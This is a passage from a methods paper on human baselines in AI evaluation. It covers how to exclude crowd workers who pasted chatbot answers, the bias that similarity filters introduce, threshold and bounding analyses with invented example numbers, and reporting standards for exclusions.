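The person applying an exclusion rule should also not see the results or, if possible, the answers. A rule based on records of pasting is easy to apply without seeing the answers, but judging style requires reading them. Blinding and preregistration don't remove the bias of a similarity filter, and they make it harder to respond to unexpected problems, such as 20 submissions that evidently come from one person. The researcher can still exclude these if the report also gives the result under the original rule.

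If researchers have only the answers and must filter them by similarity, they can at least measure the outcome in another way. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had people rate 90 pairs of chatbot answers for similarity. The cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings correlated at 0.417 with the ratings of meaning and at 0.140 with the ratings of form, such as length and layout. The second correlation could be due to chance.

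In the earlier example with the normal distribution, the filter shifted average similarity by 0.2 standard deviations, and the average of any other trait by 0.2 times its correlation with similarity. If these correlations held for survey answers, the shift would be about 0.08 standard deviations for meaning as people judge it and 0.03 for form. The bias would be less than half as large as when the filter and the outcome use the same embeddings. However, human ratings are slow to collect, and someone has to check that the raters don't use AI either.

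### Results under several thresholds

Repeating an analysis at several thresholds takes little work. Suppose unaided people's similarity scores have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.12, as before. In one version of the study, nobody uses AI. In the other, 10% of the answers are pasted AI output, whose scores have a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.03. The table shows the average similarity after filtering. The correct value is 0.600 in both versions.

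| Answers deleted | Average if nobody used AI | Average if 10% used AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.632 |
| Above 0.90 | 0.598 | 0.606 |
| Above 0.85 | 0.594 | 0.595 |
| Above 0.80 | 0.587 | 0.587 |
| Above 0.75 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| Above 0.70 | 0.558 | 0.558 |

At thresholds of 0.85 and below, the two versions are almost identical. The filter has already removed nearly all the pasted text, so any further fall in the average comes from deleting honest people's answers. Contamination can therefore be detected only at the highest thresholds. A steep drop there, followed by a slow decline at lower thresholds, suggests a separate group of pasted answers, like the one in the 2024 cyberbullying survey.

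The pattern would be much less clear if workers had reworded the chatbot's text, because their similarity scores would overlap with those of unaided people. Reporting results at several thresholds also lets readers choose the result they prefer, so the researcher should name the main threshold in advance.

### Bounding the human result

The true figure can fall outside the range between the result with the flagged people and the result without them. But a researcher can use the counts alone to calculate the full range of possible figures, covering every combination of flagged people who might have been honest.

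Suppose 474 of 1,000 people judge an action permissible, and a model outputs "permissible" 70% of the time. The table compares a process rule that flags 80 of the people with a similarity filter that flags 250. All the numbers are invented.

| | Process rule | Similarity filter |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged people | 920, of whom 414 say permissible | 750, of whom 254 say permissible |
| Flagged people | 80, of whom 60 say permissible | 250, of whom 220 say permissible |
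| Result with everyone included | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Result without the flagged people | 45.0% | 33.9% |
| Lowest possible result | 44.0% | 32.6% |
| Highest possible result | 48.4% | 48.9% |

The lowest result assumes that, among the flagged people, only those who said the action was not permissible were honest. For the process rule, this adds 20 people who disagreed with the model to the unflagged group, so 414 out of 940 agreed with it. The highest result assumes that only the 60 flagged people who agreed with the model were honest, so 474 out of 980 agreed with it.

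The gap between people and the model is therefore between 21.6 and 26 points with the process rule, and between 21.1 and 37.4 points with the similarity filter. Both ranges are consistent with a claim that people and the model differ by at least 20 points. But a researcher who reported only the result after similarity filtering would give the gap as 36 points, and the true gap could be 15 points smaller.

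These limits assume that no unflagged person used AI. If the process rule missed up to 46 AI users, 5% of the unflagged people, and all of them submitted the model's usual answer, the lowest possible human share falls to 368 out of 894, or 41.2%, and the largest possible gap rises to 28.8 points. The smallest gap doesn't change, because missed answers that agree with the model can only have made people look more like it than they are. Sampling error extends the range by about three points at each end.

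The range this method gives may be too wide to be useful. Its width depends mainly on how many people the rule flags, so a filter that deletes a quarter of the sample will usually leave a lot of uncertainty. A researcher can narrow the range with outside evidence, for instance by assuming that at least half of the flagged people used AI, but should say where that assumption comes from.

### What reporting standards require

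A reader can do such a calculation only if the researchers report whom they excluded and what those people answered. Standards for human baselines don't consistently require this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a proposed standard for how AI developers report tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. For human baselines, its summary checklist covers the sample and its recruitment, the performance statistics, differences between the human and AI tests, and how the researchers elicited people's performance. It has no separate item on exclusions or on participants' AI use, though a developer could mention AI use when describing how people took the test.

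*Whose Assessment of Distress?*, a paper for a conference on web and social media, has an accompanying checklist. The checklist's crowdsourcing section covers instructions, risks to participants, pay and data storage, but not AI use or exclusions. Aquilina and colleagues described their safeguards anyway.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) goes much further. It covers experiments that compare people given access to AI with people who don't have it, where secret AI use in the comparison group would directly spoil the result. Its 33 guidelines include requirements to set exclusion rules in advance, report every exclusion with counts and reasons, and analyse the data with and without the excluded people. Others call for tracking actual AI use with logs or screen recordings, and for stating whether the analysts knew who was in which group. Nobody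 has yet tested whether following these guidelines improves research, and smaller teams may find them demanding. But the exclusion guidelines take little effort to follow and would suit any human baseline.

Whether participants may use AI matters as much to the comparison as which annotations are removed. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the majority vote of human participants was correct on 49.9% of the questions, and GPT-5-mini was correct on 68.9%. The paper calls the human condition "unassisted", meaning that the researchers showed participants no AI suggestions, but mentions only in an appendix that participants could use their own AI tools. A reader could easily mistake the 19-point gap for one between a model and people working without AI.
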